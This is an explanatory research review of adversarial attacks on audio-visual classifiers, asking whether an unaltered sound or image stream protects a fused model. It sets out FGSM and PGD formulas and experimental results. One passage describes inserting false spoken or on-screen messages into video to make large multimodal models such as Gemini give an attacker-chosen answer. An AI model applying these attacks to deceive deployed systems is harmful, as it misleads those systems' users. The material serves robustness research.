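# Does combining sound and image protect a model when only one of them is attacked?

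## What is a single-stream attack, and what would count as protection?

An audio-visual model is a machine-learning model that processes the sound and images of a recording together. Such models are used to label the event in a video clip, transcribe speech with the help of lip movements, recognise people by voice and face, or answer questions about a film. Each of the two inputs is a stream (usually called a "modality" in research papers), and a model that bases one prediction on both streams is a fused model.

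Like other neural networks, fused models are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input, limited in size and optimised to cause an error. People often cannot see or hear them. In a single-stream attack, the attacker alters only the sound or only the images. A joint attack alters both. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that combine sound, video and text, describes sound-only attacks as realistic but little studied. Whether the unaltered stream protects the model depends partly on how the model combines its streams and partly on what counts as protection.

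### From clip to label

Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, built a small event classifier. Its input is six seconds of sound and the single video frame from the middle of that stretch. The sound encoder, a network of eight convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters along the signal), reduces the waveform's 66,150 amplitude values to 512 numbers. The image encoder, a standard image network called ResNet18, reduces the frame to another 512. The model fuses the two lists by placing them end to end. The last layer computes a score for each event class as a weighted sum of these 1,024 numbers, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model predicts the most probable class. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks.

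This is middle fusion, since the streams meet as intermediate features. In early fusion they meet near the input. For example, a single network might take the video frames and a spectrogram (a picture of the sound's frequencies over time) stacked into one array. Late fusion runs two complete classifiers and combines their predictions, for example by averaging the probabilities. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, write middle and late fusion as one formula, h(g₁(x₁), g₂(x₂), …), in which each g processes a single stream and h combines the outputs.

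The line between middle and late fusion is not sharp. In *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out that when a single linear layer follows the joined sound and image features, every class score is the sum of a sound term, an image term and a constant. This is equivalent to adding the scores of two linear classifiers, one for each stream, although the model learns them together. Gated fusion, which Tian and Xu also tried, can't be split this way because it multiplies the features of one stream by those of the other.

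### The attacker's problem

Write a for the sound, v for the images, y for the correct label, F for the fused model and L for the loss. The attacker looks for a sound perturbation δₐ and an image perturbation δᵥ that

maximise L(F(a + δₐ, v + δᵥ), y), subject to ‖δₐ‖ ≤ εₐ and ‖δᵥ‖ ≤ εᵥ.

The attacker tries to make the model as wrong as possible while keeping changes to the sound within εₐ and changes to the images within εᵥ, limits called budgets. The bars stand for a norm, a measure of size. Under the maximum norm, the budget limits the change to any single pixel or sound sample. Under the Euclidean norm, it limits the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. A single-stream attack sets one budget to zero. If εᵥ = 0, for example, the images are unchanged and the attacker chooses only δₐ.

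The budgets are separate because the streams are measured in different units. Yang, Lin and colleagues allowed 8/256 for video frames and 0.8 for sound spectrograms in the same experiment. These numbers don't show which stream was attacked more heavily, and they wouldn't even if they were equal.

The clean images, v, also stay in the formula when their perturbation budget is zero. An attacker therefore computes δₐ with v included and finds the sound perturbation that works best with those particular images, whereas noise from a broken microphone isn't optimized in this way.

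Two methods of solving the problem recur throughout this literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For an attack on the sound alone it is

a′ = a + εₐ · sign(∇ₐ L(F(a, v), y)).

The gradient ∇ₐL gives, for every sound sample, how the loss would change if that sample rose slightly. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry and moves every sample once, by the full budget, in the direction that raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method as designed for speed rather than for finding the best perturbation.

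Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in small steps:

a⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ a⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₐ L(F(a⁽ᵗ⁾, v), y)) ].

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back inside the budget if a step leaves it. The attacker computes a fresh gradient after each step, which is why PGD usually does more damage than FGSM on the same budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from two datasets of very small images, so applying the conjecture to fused models is an extrapolation, though a common one. Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual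 Learning*, wrote out PGD for sound only, for images only and for both. Their version divides the gradient by its length, which suits a Euclidean budget, whereas the formula above uses the gradient's sign.

### What the attacker knows

Both formulas need the model's gradients. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the gradients and the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and must instead query the model and observe its answers, or compute a perturbation on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that joint FGSM attacks on event classifiers succeeded up to 78.3% of the time on the model that supplied the gradients, and 31.7% of the time on average on seven other models. White-box results are therefore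 the better test of whether a model resists attack at all, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives worst-case testing as the main reason for studying white-box attacks.

An adaptive attack targets the defence as well as the model. For example, if a detector screens the input, the attacker optimises against the detector and the classifier together. NIST describes a history of defences that looked effective against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones. One research team used adaptive attacks to get past 13 published defences.

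All of this assumes that the attacker computes a new perturbation for each clip. A universal perturbation is a single δₐ that the attacker chooses to raise the average loss over many clips and adds to each of them. It is harder to find and generally weaker on any one clip, but the attacker can prepare it before knowing what the microphone will pick up.

### Why two streams look safer than one

The argument that combining sound and image protects a model is based on redundancy. A barking dog is visible as well as audible, so a model that loses the sound still has the picture. Yang, Lin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a camera, a laser scanner and a microphone. If one of them fails to detect a truck, the others should be enough. Li, Qu and colleagues call this a "vague notion" in the field, but agree that it is right in terms of information, since the model receives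 the same fact twice. Tian and Xu compare combining sound and image to human perception, which also benefits from several senses but can still fail. In the McGurk effect, for example, people who hear one speech sound while watching lips form another perceive a third.

Having two streams helps against ordinary faults. Suppose the sound is useless in one clip out of ten and the images in one out of ten, independently (invented figures). Both are then useless in only one clip out of a hundred. But this calculation applies only if a faulty stream is merely useless. Static gives little support to any particular wrong label, whereas an adversarial perturbation gives a wrong label as much support as the perturbation budget allows. A missing stream is even easier to handle than static, because silence or a black frame is obvious and designers can train a model to cope with it, but an adversarial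 soundtrack seems normal.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained how much stronger an attack can be than random noise. A linear unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the changes add up and shift the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. If each input moves by ε in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel. The expected shift is then zero, and the typical shift grows only with √n. For the 66,150 sound samples of Tian and Xu's classifier, √n is about 257, so with weights of equal size, the worst-case attack would shift the total about 257 times as far as random noise of the same amplitude typically would.

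Real networks are not linear, but the square-root factor still applies when the boundary between the classes is nearly flat. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that, under this condition, random noise must be larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor of the order of √d to change the classification, where d is the number of input values. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an earlier worked example, in which the factor is at least 15 for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs.

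The same theorem gives no reason to expect much safety from merely restricting an attacker to part of the input. Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker confined to m randomly chosen directions out of d. This attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as large as an unrestricted attacker does, which is ten times as large for one direction in a hundred but only 1.4 times for half of them. A sound track is not a random set of directions, so this factor does not apply directly to an attack on sound alone. The attacker would need a smaller increase if the model depends heavily on sound, and could do nothing if the model ignores it.

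So a model's accuracy under random noise is poor evidence of how well it withstands attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, where their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM inputs. Training with random noise left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. Fused models show a similar contrast. When Zhang, Liang and colleagues blanked out random parts of a clip, up to a fifth of its length, their classifier still got at least half of the clips right. FGSM succeeded up to 78.3% of the time on a model that differed from this one only in how it joined the streams.

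By 2025, NIST had concluded that redundancy between streams does not necessarily make a model more robust when an attacker perturbs one of them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) go further in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, arguing that the dependence between streams makes fused models easier to attack. Deciding between these views requires a standard of comparison.

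### Three comparisons

Suppose a fused model gets 50% of clips right while someone attacks its sound input. Whether that counts as protection depends on which accuracy we compare it with.

- **Clean comparison:** the same fused model with both streams intact. The difference is the damage done.
- **Same-attack comparison:** a model trained on sound only, under an attack on its sound with the same budget. If the fused model does better, adding images has helped a sound classifier to withstand the attack.
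- **Untouched-stream comparison:** a model trained on images only, which the attack cannot reach. If the fused model does worse, ignoring the sound would have been better than using it.

A fused model can pass the same-attack comparison easily and still fail the untouched-stream comparison. The accuracies in this table are invented percentages.

| Model | Both streams clean | Sound attacked | Images attacked |
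|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 60 | 5 | 60 |
| Images only | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Fused model P | 90 | 50 | 30 |
| Fused model Q | 90 | 84 | 65 |
| Fused model R | 81 | 80 | 10 |

Under the sound attack, model P falls from 90% to 50%. That is well above the sound-only model's 5%, but the image-only model gets 80% on the same clips, so model P would have scored 30 points higher if it had used only images. Model Q behaves as it should if the redundancy argument is right. Whichever stream is attacked, it stays more accurate than a model that uses only the other one. Model R loses very little accuracy under the sound attack, but only because it has learned to rely almost entirely on images. Sound adds just one point to its accuracy, and an attack on the images lowers it to 10%, where a sound-only model would have kept 60%. A result for one attacked stream should therefore be reported with the clean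 accuracy and the result for an attack on the other stream.

Yang, Lin and colleagues stress the same-attack comparison, while Tian and Xu stress the untouched-stream comparison, which their fused classifiers failed.

The redundancy argument is that the intact stream will be enough without anyone having to point it out, so comparing the combined model with the untouched stream alone is a fair test of that argument. The comparison is arguably too strict for judging the engineers, because unplugging the microphone requires knowing that the sound is false, and a contradiction between two streams doesn't show which one to trust. With three streams, as in the work of Yang, Lin and colleagues, the two intact ones can outvote the third.

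The attack also has to be fair and strong. Li, Qu and colleagues kept the budget and the number of steps the same for their single-stream and fused models, because the same-attack comparison means little otherwise. A fused model has failed if one-step FGSM drops its accuracy below that of the untouched stream alone, since a better attack could only lower it further. But a model that stays above that level under FGSM may still fall below it under a stronger attack such as PGD.

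## Does a second stream help an event classifier under attack?

Much of the evidence on this question still comes from Tian and Xu's 2021 experiments. Besides the fused classifier described above, they trained one classifier on sound alone and another on images alone, and attacked all of them. Their results therefore allow all three comparisons, though only for small networks.

### Data, attacks and budgets

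The paper uses two collections of video. MIT-MUSIC holds solo performances on 11 instruments, with clean and synchronised sound. Tian and Xu trained on 312 of its videos, validated on 104 and tested on another 104. Kinetics-Sounds is larger, and in some of its clips the sound has little to do with the picture. It has 15,516 ten-second YouTube clips of 27 activities, such as ripping paper and tap dancing, and 3,103 of them form the test set. The paper's supplement adds AVE, a set of 4,143 videos of 28 kinds of event, with 402 for testing. If redundancy protects a classifier, the effect should be clearest on MIT-MUSIC, because the instrument is usually both visible and audible.

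Tian and Xu used white-box attacks with budgets measured in the maximum norm. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and the momentum iterative method, the last two with ten steps each. The momentum method is a variant of PGD in which each step follows a running total of the gradients. This keeps the direction steadier and makes the search less likely to stop at a poor local solution.

Under an FGSM attack on the image, the fused classifier scores 25.00% on MIT-MUSIC in one of the paper's tables and 45.19% in another because the tables use different attack budgets. The table that compares attack methods uses 0.12 for attacks on one stream and 0.06 per stream for joint attacks, while the table that compares defences uses 0.06 throughout. The joint attack has the same budget in both tables, and the classifier scores 15.38% in both. The tables include results for attacked single-stream classifiers only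 for the 0.06 budget, so the comparisons have to use that budget.

### Better than one attacked stream, worse than one clean stream

The table shows accuracy, in per cent, under FGSM at 0.06. For each single-stream model, the column for an attack on the other stream repeats the model's clean accuracy.

| Test set | Model | Both streams clean | Sound attacked | Image attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
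| MIT-MUSIC | Fused | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| | Sound only | 59.62 | 0.00 | 59.62 | 0.00 |
| | Image only | 81.73 | 81.73 | 11.54 | 11.54 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | Fused | 72.42 | 36.40 | 26.35 | 8.09 |
| | Sound only | 35.99 | 1.87 | 35.99 | 1.87 |
| | Image only | 66.08 | 66.08 | 18.72 | 18.72 |
| AVE | Fused | 70.40 | 40.55 | 24.88 | 8.71 |
| | Sound only | 29.85 | 1.24 | 29.85 | 1.24 |
| | Image only | 65.17 | 65.17 | 17.66 | 17.66 |

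Attacking either the sound or the image alone greatly reduces the fused classifier's accuracy. On MIT-MUSIC, it gets 92 of the 104 clips right without an attack, 54 when the sound is attacked and 47 when the image is attacked. On Kinetics-Sounds, attacking the sound cuts its accuracy by half, and attacking the image cuts it by nearly two thirds.

In the same-attack comparison, adding a clean second stream improves accuracy every time. On MIT-MUSIC, the sound-only classifier gets no clips right when the sound is attacked, while the fused classifier, which also has a clean image, gets more than half right. When the image is attacked, the fused classifier scores 45.19% and the image-only classifier 11.54%. Clean sound adds much less on the other two datasets, about seven or eight percentage points, because the sound-only classifiers there are poor even without an attack.

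In all six cases, the fused classifier does worse than the classifier that uses only the untouched stream. When the sound is attacked on MIT-MUSIC, the image-only classifier gets 81.73% and the fused one 51.92%, although both receive the same clean frame. The gap is also about 30 points on Kinetics-Sounds, and about 25 on AVE. When the image is attacked, the fused classifier does worse than the sound-only one by 14, 10 and 5 points on the same three datasets.

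The attack on the image harms the fused classifier more than the attack on the sound in every row, even though these gaps are smaller. The gaps are smaller because an attack on the image has a larger lead to erase. On MIT-MUSIC, the clean fused classifier starts 30 clips ahead of the sound-only one but only seven ahead of the image-only one. Once an attack on the sound makes the fused classifier lose more than those seven clips, the image-only classifier does better.

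Fusion must therefore still help when the attack is weak enough. In Tian and Xu's plots of accuracy against attack strength, the fused classifier falls below the unattacked single-stream classifier only as the perturbations grow. However, the horizontal axes run to 0.012, while the tables use 0.06 and 0.12, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two scales. The plots are good evidence that the accuracy curves cross, but poor evidence of the attack strength at which they do.

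Under joint attacks, the second stream mostly hurts the classifier by giving the attacker another input to perturb. With FGSM on both streams, the fused classifier does slightly better than an attacked image-only classifier on MIT-MUSIC (16 clips against 12), but much worse on the other two datasets, including Kinetics-Sounds (8.09% against 18.72%).

### Stronger attacks

The FGSM results flatter the classifier. Under the momentum attack at the same budget of 0.06, Tian and Xu report these accuracies:

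| Test set | Attack on | Fused | Same attack on a single-stream model | Untouched stream alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | Sound | 20.19 | 0.00 | 81.73 |
| | Image | 16.35 | 11.54 | 59.62 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | Sound | 11.18 | 0.10 | 66.08 |
| | Image | 9.63 | 5.77 | 35.99 |
| AVE | Sound | 15.17 | 0.00 | 65.17 |
| | Image | 10.20 | 5.22 | 29.85 |

Under the momentum attack, the fused classifier still beats a single-stream classifier attacked in the same way, but by less. On MIT-MUSIC, its lead when the image is attacked shrinks from 35 clips to five. (Oddly, image-only accuracy there is 11.54% under both attack methods, although the momentum attack cuts it by more than two thirds on the other sets.) When the sound is attacked, the fused classifier's shortfall against the untouched image stream roughly doubles, to between 50 and 62 points.

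Nobody knows in advance which stream will be attacked, but a system could pick either the sound-only or the image-only classifier at random for each clip. Under the attack on the sound, this would average at least 40.9% on MIT-MUSIC, halfway between 0.00% for the sound-only classifier and 81.73% for the image-only one. The fused classifier gets 20.19%. Random choice also scores higher in the other five cases in the table, usually about twice as high. Under FGSM, random choice and the fused classifier score much closer together, and the fused classifier is ahead in five of the six cases.

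Tossing a coin to choose which stream to classify from would get only about 71% of clean MIT-MUSIC clips right, compared with 88% for the fused classifier, so nobody would deploy it. But under attack, it can do twice as well as the fused classifier without any information about which stream is false. The lack of that information therefore can't fully explain the fused classifier's losses.

Little of the protection is left at an attack strength of 0.12. On MIT-MUSIC, Tian and Xu's momentum attack on the sound cuts the fused classifier's accuracy to 6.73%, even though the image is clean. Random guessing among the 11 instruments would give 9%. Attacking the image instead cuts accuracy to 1.92%, which is only two clips classified correctly. On Kinetics-Sounds, accuracy falls to 3.87% when the sound is attacked and 1.55% when the image is attacked. PGD is nearly as damaging. Attacking the sound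 leaves accuracy at 13.46% on MIT-MUSIC and 6.22% on Kinetics-Sounds, and attacking the image leaves it at 1.92% and 1.90%.

Results at the two budgets also show that FGSM can be misleading by itself. On MIT-MUSIC, doubling the budget for the attack on the sound lowered the fused classifier's accuracy only from 51.92% to 50.00% under FGSM, but from 20.19% to 6.73% under the momentum attack. The gradient describes the loss only near the original clip, so lengthening FGSM's single step soon gains nothing. The small drop under FGSM therefore reflects a limit of the attack and is not evidence that the clean image secures about half of the clips whatever happens to the sound.

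### A false sound moves the picture's focus

Tian and Xu also attacked a model that finds the source of a sound in the picture. Its image encoder keeps a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the frame. The model multiplies the sound's feature vector fₐ with the vector fᵢ of each region and turns the results into weights:

wᵢ = exp(fₐ · fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fₐ · fⱼ).

The event classifier then uses the weighted sum of the regions instead of the ordinary image features. Training uses only event labels, not object positions. The weights still end up concentrated on whatever makes the sound, because those regions help most in predicting the label, so a map of the weights shows where the source is.

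On clean clips, the map highlighted the source of the sound, such as the cello or the hands shuffling cards. Under attack, it highlighted regions that made no sound, whether the attacker altered the sound, the frame or both. The attacker only had to raise the classification loss and needed no access to any measure of localisation error.

The sound-only attack is the most instructive case. Every pixel is clean, but the model uses the sound vector to compute every weight, so a false sound changes which parts of the frame the classifier uses. In this design, an attack on the sound therefore also alters the visual information that reaches the final layer. The evidence is a set of example pictures of events such as frying, a crying baby and a moving bus. Tian and Xu give no localisation score, so the pictures show that the attack can work, but not how often it does.

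### How much weight the 2021 figures can bear

MIT-MUSIC has only 104 test clips, so an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way. The 30-point shortfall under the attack on the sound is too large to be sampling error. The 14-point shortfall under the FGSM attack on the image is only just larger than chance would explain, and the five-point shortfall on AVE could be due to chance. Kinetics-Sounds has 3,103 test clips, enough for its ten-point shortfall to establish the direction of the effect. Under the momentum attack, all the shortfalls are far too large to be sampling error. Tian and Xu report no repeated training runs, so the variation between trained networks is unknown.

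The budgets are harder to judge because Tian and Xu don't state the scale of the inputs. They call the changes to the frames almost imperceptible, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.06 is about 15 of the usual 255 brightness levels, which a careful viewer might notice. If sound samples run from −1 to 1, an FGSM perturbation of 0.06 is noise 24 decibels below the loudest possible signal, which listeners would hear in any quiet passage. If the inputs were rescaled before entering the network, both perturbations would be smaller. The results are therefore better evidence of how the fused classifier compares with single-stream classifiers at a given budget than of what an attacker could do unnoticed.

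The networks were also modest. The image encoder was pretrained, but the paper mentions no pretraining for the sound encoder, which had 312 videos to learn from on MIT-MUSIC. That may be why the sound-only classifiers are so weak. Using a single frame per clip matters too, though it is hard to predict whether it helps or hurts. More frames would give the classifier more clean evidence when the sound is attacked, but would also give an image attacker more pixels to alter. The choice of fusion method is less of a concern. All the figures here use concatenation, which held up best of the five methods Tian and Xu tried, and all five failed the untouched-stream comparison.

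### Later and larger classifiers

The 2024 study by Yang, Wei and colleagues is the closest to a repeat. They used a version of Kinetics-Sounds with 31 classes, three frames per clip and a ResNet18 encoder for each stream. Their ordinary fused classifier got 64.3% of clean clips right. PGD on the sound reduced this to 11.0%, while PGD on the images reduced it only slightly, to 61.6%. For comparison, they removed one stream from the fused classifier rather than training single-stream models. It scored 23.0% without sound and 48.0% without images.

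So the classifier did 12 points worse with attacked sound than with no sound, which agrees with Tian and Xu, but it did better with attacked images than with no images. The limit on the size of the attack may explain this. Yang, Wei and colleagues allowed a Euclidean length of 1.0 for each stream, whereas changing every value of a standard 224-by-224 colour frame by 0.06 gives a length of about 23. Unless the two teams scaled their pixels very differently, the later attack on the images was far weaker. A classifier with one stream removed is also a weaker baseline than one trained on the remaining stream alone.

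The same authors attacked a transformer, a more recent type of network, on VGGSound, a collection with 309 classes. It scored 43.1% when they used PGD to alter the images and 22.8% when they used it to alter the sound. They give no result for either stream alone, so we can't tell whether the second stream helped.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues, from the same university as Tian and Xu, tested stronger attacks on eight classifiers in 2025, again using Kinetics-Sounds and MIT-MUSIC. One attack targets features that stay constant over time. Another pushes a clip's sound and image features apart. Combined, the two succeeded 95.2% of the time across the eight Kinetics-Sounds classifiers, and when perturbations computed on seven classifiers were tried on the eighth, every attack succeeded. Repeated FGSM steps didn't always beat a single step, whereas the ranking was consistent in Tian and Xu's tables.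 All these attacks altered both streams, so the results show that fused classifiers were still easy to fool in 2025, but not whether a clean stream protects them. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), a survey, cites these attacks among its evidence that multimodal models are susceptible to attack.

For large classifiers, the available results on corrupting a single stream concern ordinary faults rather than attacks. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Tian co-authored, degrades clips with 15 kinds of corruption, including random noise, rain and crowds. One model tested was CAV-MAE, a pretrained transformer with 191 million parameters. At the highest severity, its accuracy on VGGSound fell from 65.50% to 56.04% with corrupted video, 50.48% with corrupted sound and 35.54% with both. On the benchmark's version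 of Kinetics-Sounds, it fell from 88.10% to 75.46% with corrupted video, about 81% with corrupted sound and 58.15% with both.

On both datasets, the loss from corrupting the two streams together was larger than the sum of the separate losses (30 points versus 24 on VGGSound, and 30 versus 20 on Kinetics-Sounds). This is expected if the streams are redundant, because a clean stream then makes up for part of the damage to the other. However, Maharana and colleagues did not optimise their corruptions against the model, so their results can't show how CAV-MAE would perform against an attacker who did.

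Li, Qu and colleagues attacked single streams on AudioSet, a much larger collection of clips, but they tested only networks from 2022 or earlier. No one appears to have published all three comparisons for CAV-MAE or another event classifier of its generation.

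## Is the sound or the image the weaker point?

Some studies of audio-visual attacks alter only the sound. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) did this with event classifiers in *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the Lens of Adversary*, and *SoundBreak* does it with larger question-answering models. Such experiments can show that altering the sound is enough to cause errors, but not that sound is the weaker stream, because they don't attack the images. Yang, Wei and colleagues attacked each stream separately and found that attacking the sound did more damage under every training method they tried. Other teams have found the reverse, sometimes on the same dataset.

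### One attack, two datasets

Li, Qu and colleagues found the clearest reversal in 2022, when they used the same fused classifier design on two datasets. AudioSet has about two million ten-second YouTube clips, labelled with 527 types of sound event. Their version of Kinetics-Sounds has 34 activity classes and 1,504 test clips. One branch of the network receives Mel features, a kind of spectrogram with narrow bands at low frequencies and wide ones at high frequencies. The other is a video network that tracks changes from frame to frame. They attacked with 20-step PGD, using a Euclidean budget of 0.1 for either stream.

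An AudioSet clip can have several correct labels, so the usual measure is mean average precision. For each class, such as "siren", this measure ranks all test clips by the probability the model gives that class. For each clip that contains a siren, it then takes the share of clips up to and including that one that contain a siren. The average of these shares is the class's average precision. If there are three siren clips and they rank first, second and fifth, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/5, and the average precision is 0.87. The final score is the mean over all classes. A perfect model scores 1, and random ranking scores close to 0 when most classes are rare.

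| Attack on the fused classifier | AudioSet, mean average precision | Kinetics-Sounds, mean average precision | Kinetics-Sounds, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.427 | 0.853 | 86.5% |
| Sound only | 0.310 | 0.851 | 85.6% |
| Images only | 0.339 | 0.541 | 6.6% |
| Both | 0.182 | 0.513 | 5.0% |

On AudioSet, the sound is slightly weaker. Attacking it lowers the classifier's score by 27%, compared with 21% for the images. Li, Qu and colleagues treat the two streams as about equally robust on this dataset. On Kinetics-Sounds, the images are by far the weaker point. The classifier gets about 14 fewer of the 1,504 clips right when the sound is attacked, but it gets fewer than one in ten right when the images are attacked.

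The paper also includes a sound-only AudioSet model, which scores 0.383 on clean clips and 0.183 under attack. When only the sound is attacked, the fused classifier scores 0.310, well above the attacked sound-only model. When only the images are attacked, it scores 0.339, which is worse than the sound-only model, which would still score 0.383. The paper has no image-only model, so we can't check whether one would beat the fused classifier when only the sound is attacked. When both are attacked, the fused classifier scores 0.182, no better than the attacked sound-only model.

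The attack on the sound of Kinetics-Sounds was probably strong enough, since the same budget cut the sound-only AudioSet model's score by more than half. It more likely had little effect because the classifier hardly used the sound. Li, Qu and colleagues left a sound-only model out of their Kinetics-Sounds results because sound alone performed poorly on that dataset. Their fused classifier there resembles the invented model R above, which is safe from false sound because it depends almost entirely on the picture.

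The AudioSet results are reported only as mean average precision, so they may understate how often the attack changed the classifier's first choice. On Kinetics-Sounds, where both measures are reported, the attack on the images cuts accuracy by more than nine tenths but mean average precision by little more than a third. Accuracy depends on which class ranks first within a clip, whereas mean average precision depends on how clips rank against one another within a class. An attacker who lifts one wrong class just above the right one makes the classifier's answer wrong but can leave much of the mean average precision intact.

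### The stream that the model relies on

Li, Qu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the task. AudioSet's labels name sounds, while Kinetics-Sounds takes its labels from a dataset of human actions. Training makes a classifier rely on whichever of sound or image better predicts the labels, so attacking that one does the most harm.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues measured this reliance in 2025 without an attack. In the blanking experiment described earlier, which used Kinetics-Sounds, they also hid parts of one stream at a time. Hiding frames hurt accuracy more than hiding the same share of the sound, by a margin of 12.3%. Hiding both streams at different moments did less harm than hiding them at the same moments, presumably because one stream could then fill the gap in the other. The experiment measures how much the classifier uses each stream, not how easily an attacker could fool it through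 that stream, and the paper reports no single-stream attacks.

Yang, Wei and colleagues got the opposite result on Kinetics-Sounds, where their ordinary classifier relied more on the sound. The dataset alone therefore doesn't determine which stream matters more. The difference may arise because Yang, Wei and colleagues gave their image encoder three still frames, whereas the video network of Li, Qu and colleagues could use the movement that defines many actions. The choice of sound encoder matters too. With a transformer in place of the usual sound network, Yang, Wei and colleagues' classifier scored 33.9% without images and 27.0% without sound, a much smaller gap than in the ordinary version.

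Training can widen a small initial difference between the sound and image streams. Once one stream predicts the training labels well, the loss is low and training does little to improve the other stream's encoder. Yang, Wei and colleagues argue that this leaves the second stream with weak features, which give little support to the correct class when the first stream is attacked.

Other results fit the same rule. Tian and Xu's image-only classifiers were more accurate than their sound-only ones, and attacks on the images did more damage than attacks on the sound. On the VGGSound dataset, whose classes are audio events, attacking the sound harmed Yang, Wei and colleagues' transformer more than attacking the images did.

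The most recent comparison of sound and image uses a cruder attack on much larger models, Qwen2.5-Omni and three versions of Gemini. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added the same false message to a video either as speech or as on-screen text, which requires no gradients. An attack succeeded if the model gave the wrong answer that the attacker had chosen. On-screen text succeeded more often than speech for all four models on all three sets of questions. On WorldSense, a test whose questions draw on both sound and images, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the attacker's answer 56.7% of the time with text, 43.4% with speech and 9.5% with no attack.

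Which attack did more harm depended partly on what the questions asked about. On questions about what was visible, false text reduced the four models' accuracy by 2.6 to 10 times as much as false speech did. The two attacks did nearly equal harm when the questions were about what was audible; Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, lost 13.2 points to text and 12.1 to speech. Asking about sound therefore made attacks on the sound relatively more harmful, as the rule predicts, but the images were still vulnerable.

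This agrees with two studies of how such models use their inputs. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) reports that images contributed more than sound to the generated words in all nine models tested. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) describes an experiment that blocked the paths through which sound could influence a model's answer. Video descriptions barely got worse, and even performance on audio tasks fell by only about 10%. However, the first study also swapped soundtracks between clips and found that when a model did name the event it heard, the words depended mainly on sound, so sound can still produce a false answer even if it contributes little to ordinary ones.

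### Where the rule fails

If attacking one stream does more damage only because the classifier relies on it more, then a classifier that relies equally on both should be equally vulnerable to an attack on either. We can test this with the results of Yang, Wei and colleagues, who removed and attacked each stream under several training methods. Gradient Blending, an earlier method, keeps one stream from dominating training. Their own method, CRMT, strengthens the weaker stream's features and then adjusts the weight of each stream. The figures are percentage accuracies on Kinetics-Sounds, and the attack is PGD.

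| Training | Clean | Images removed | Sound removed | Images attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 48.0 | 23.0 | 61.6 | 11.0 |
| Gradient Blending | 70.4 | 48.3 | 43.0 | 65.6 | 15.7 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 68.2 | 32.7 |

With Gradient Blending, removing the sound hurts the classifier about as much as removing the images, but attacking the sound still does severe damage while attacking the images does only mild damage. With CRMT, removing the images hurts the classifier more than removing the sound, yet attacking the sound still does over five times as much damage as attacking the images (43 points against 8).

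The same authors' theory accounts for this. In their classifier, the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival is a weighted sum of a sound margin and an image margin, plus a constant. Call the weight of a stream c. Call τ the most that the stream's margin can move for each unit of change in the input. An attacker who alters only that stream can't change the decision with a perturbation shorter than

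(lead of the correct class) / (c · τ).

The lead is the same whichever stream the attacker chooses, so the guarantee is weaker for the stream with the larger product c · τ. The weight c measures how much the classifier relies on a stream, and τ measures how sensitive that stream is. A stream can have a large τ even if the classifier relies more on the other one. Balancing the training changes c more directly than τ. The formula gives only a lower limit on the perturbation needed, but it shows how the rule can fail, since a sensitive stream with a moderate weight may be a better target than a less sensitive one with a large weight.

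Another kind of exception appears in the experiments of Yang, Lin and colleagues on EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of videos filmed by people as they cook. Their classifier names the action from three inputs: frames, motion between frames, and sound. It gets 30.2% of actions right, and a separate model trained without sound gets 25.6%, so sound adds only 4.6 points. Yet an attack on the sound alone reduces the three-input classifier's accuracy to 0.0%, as does an attack on the frames alone or the motion alone. How much an input adds to accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an attack on it can do. Because every attack reduced accuracy to zero, these results can't show which input is weakest, though weaker attacks might have revealed a difference.

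In the same paper, the rule holds for a model that judges whether film reviewers are positive or negative from their words, voice and face. Models trained without the voice, the face or the words score 78.6%, 73.4% and 69.8% respectively, so the words are the most informative input and the voice the least. Attacks on the voice, the face or the words of the full model lower its score to 56.9%, 51.2% and 39.5% respectively. But the attack on the words replaced one word per sentence, and there is no obvious equivalent change to a voice or a face.

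### Why equal budgets aren't equal attacks

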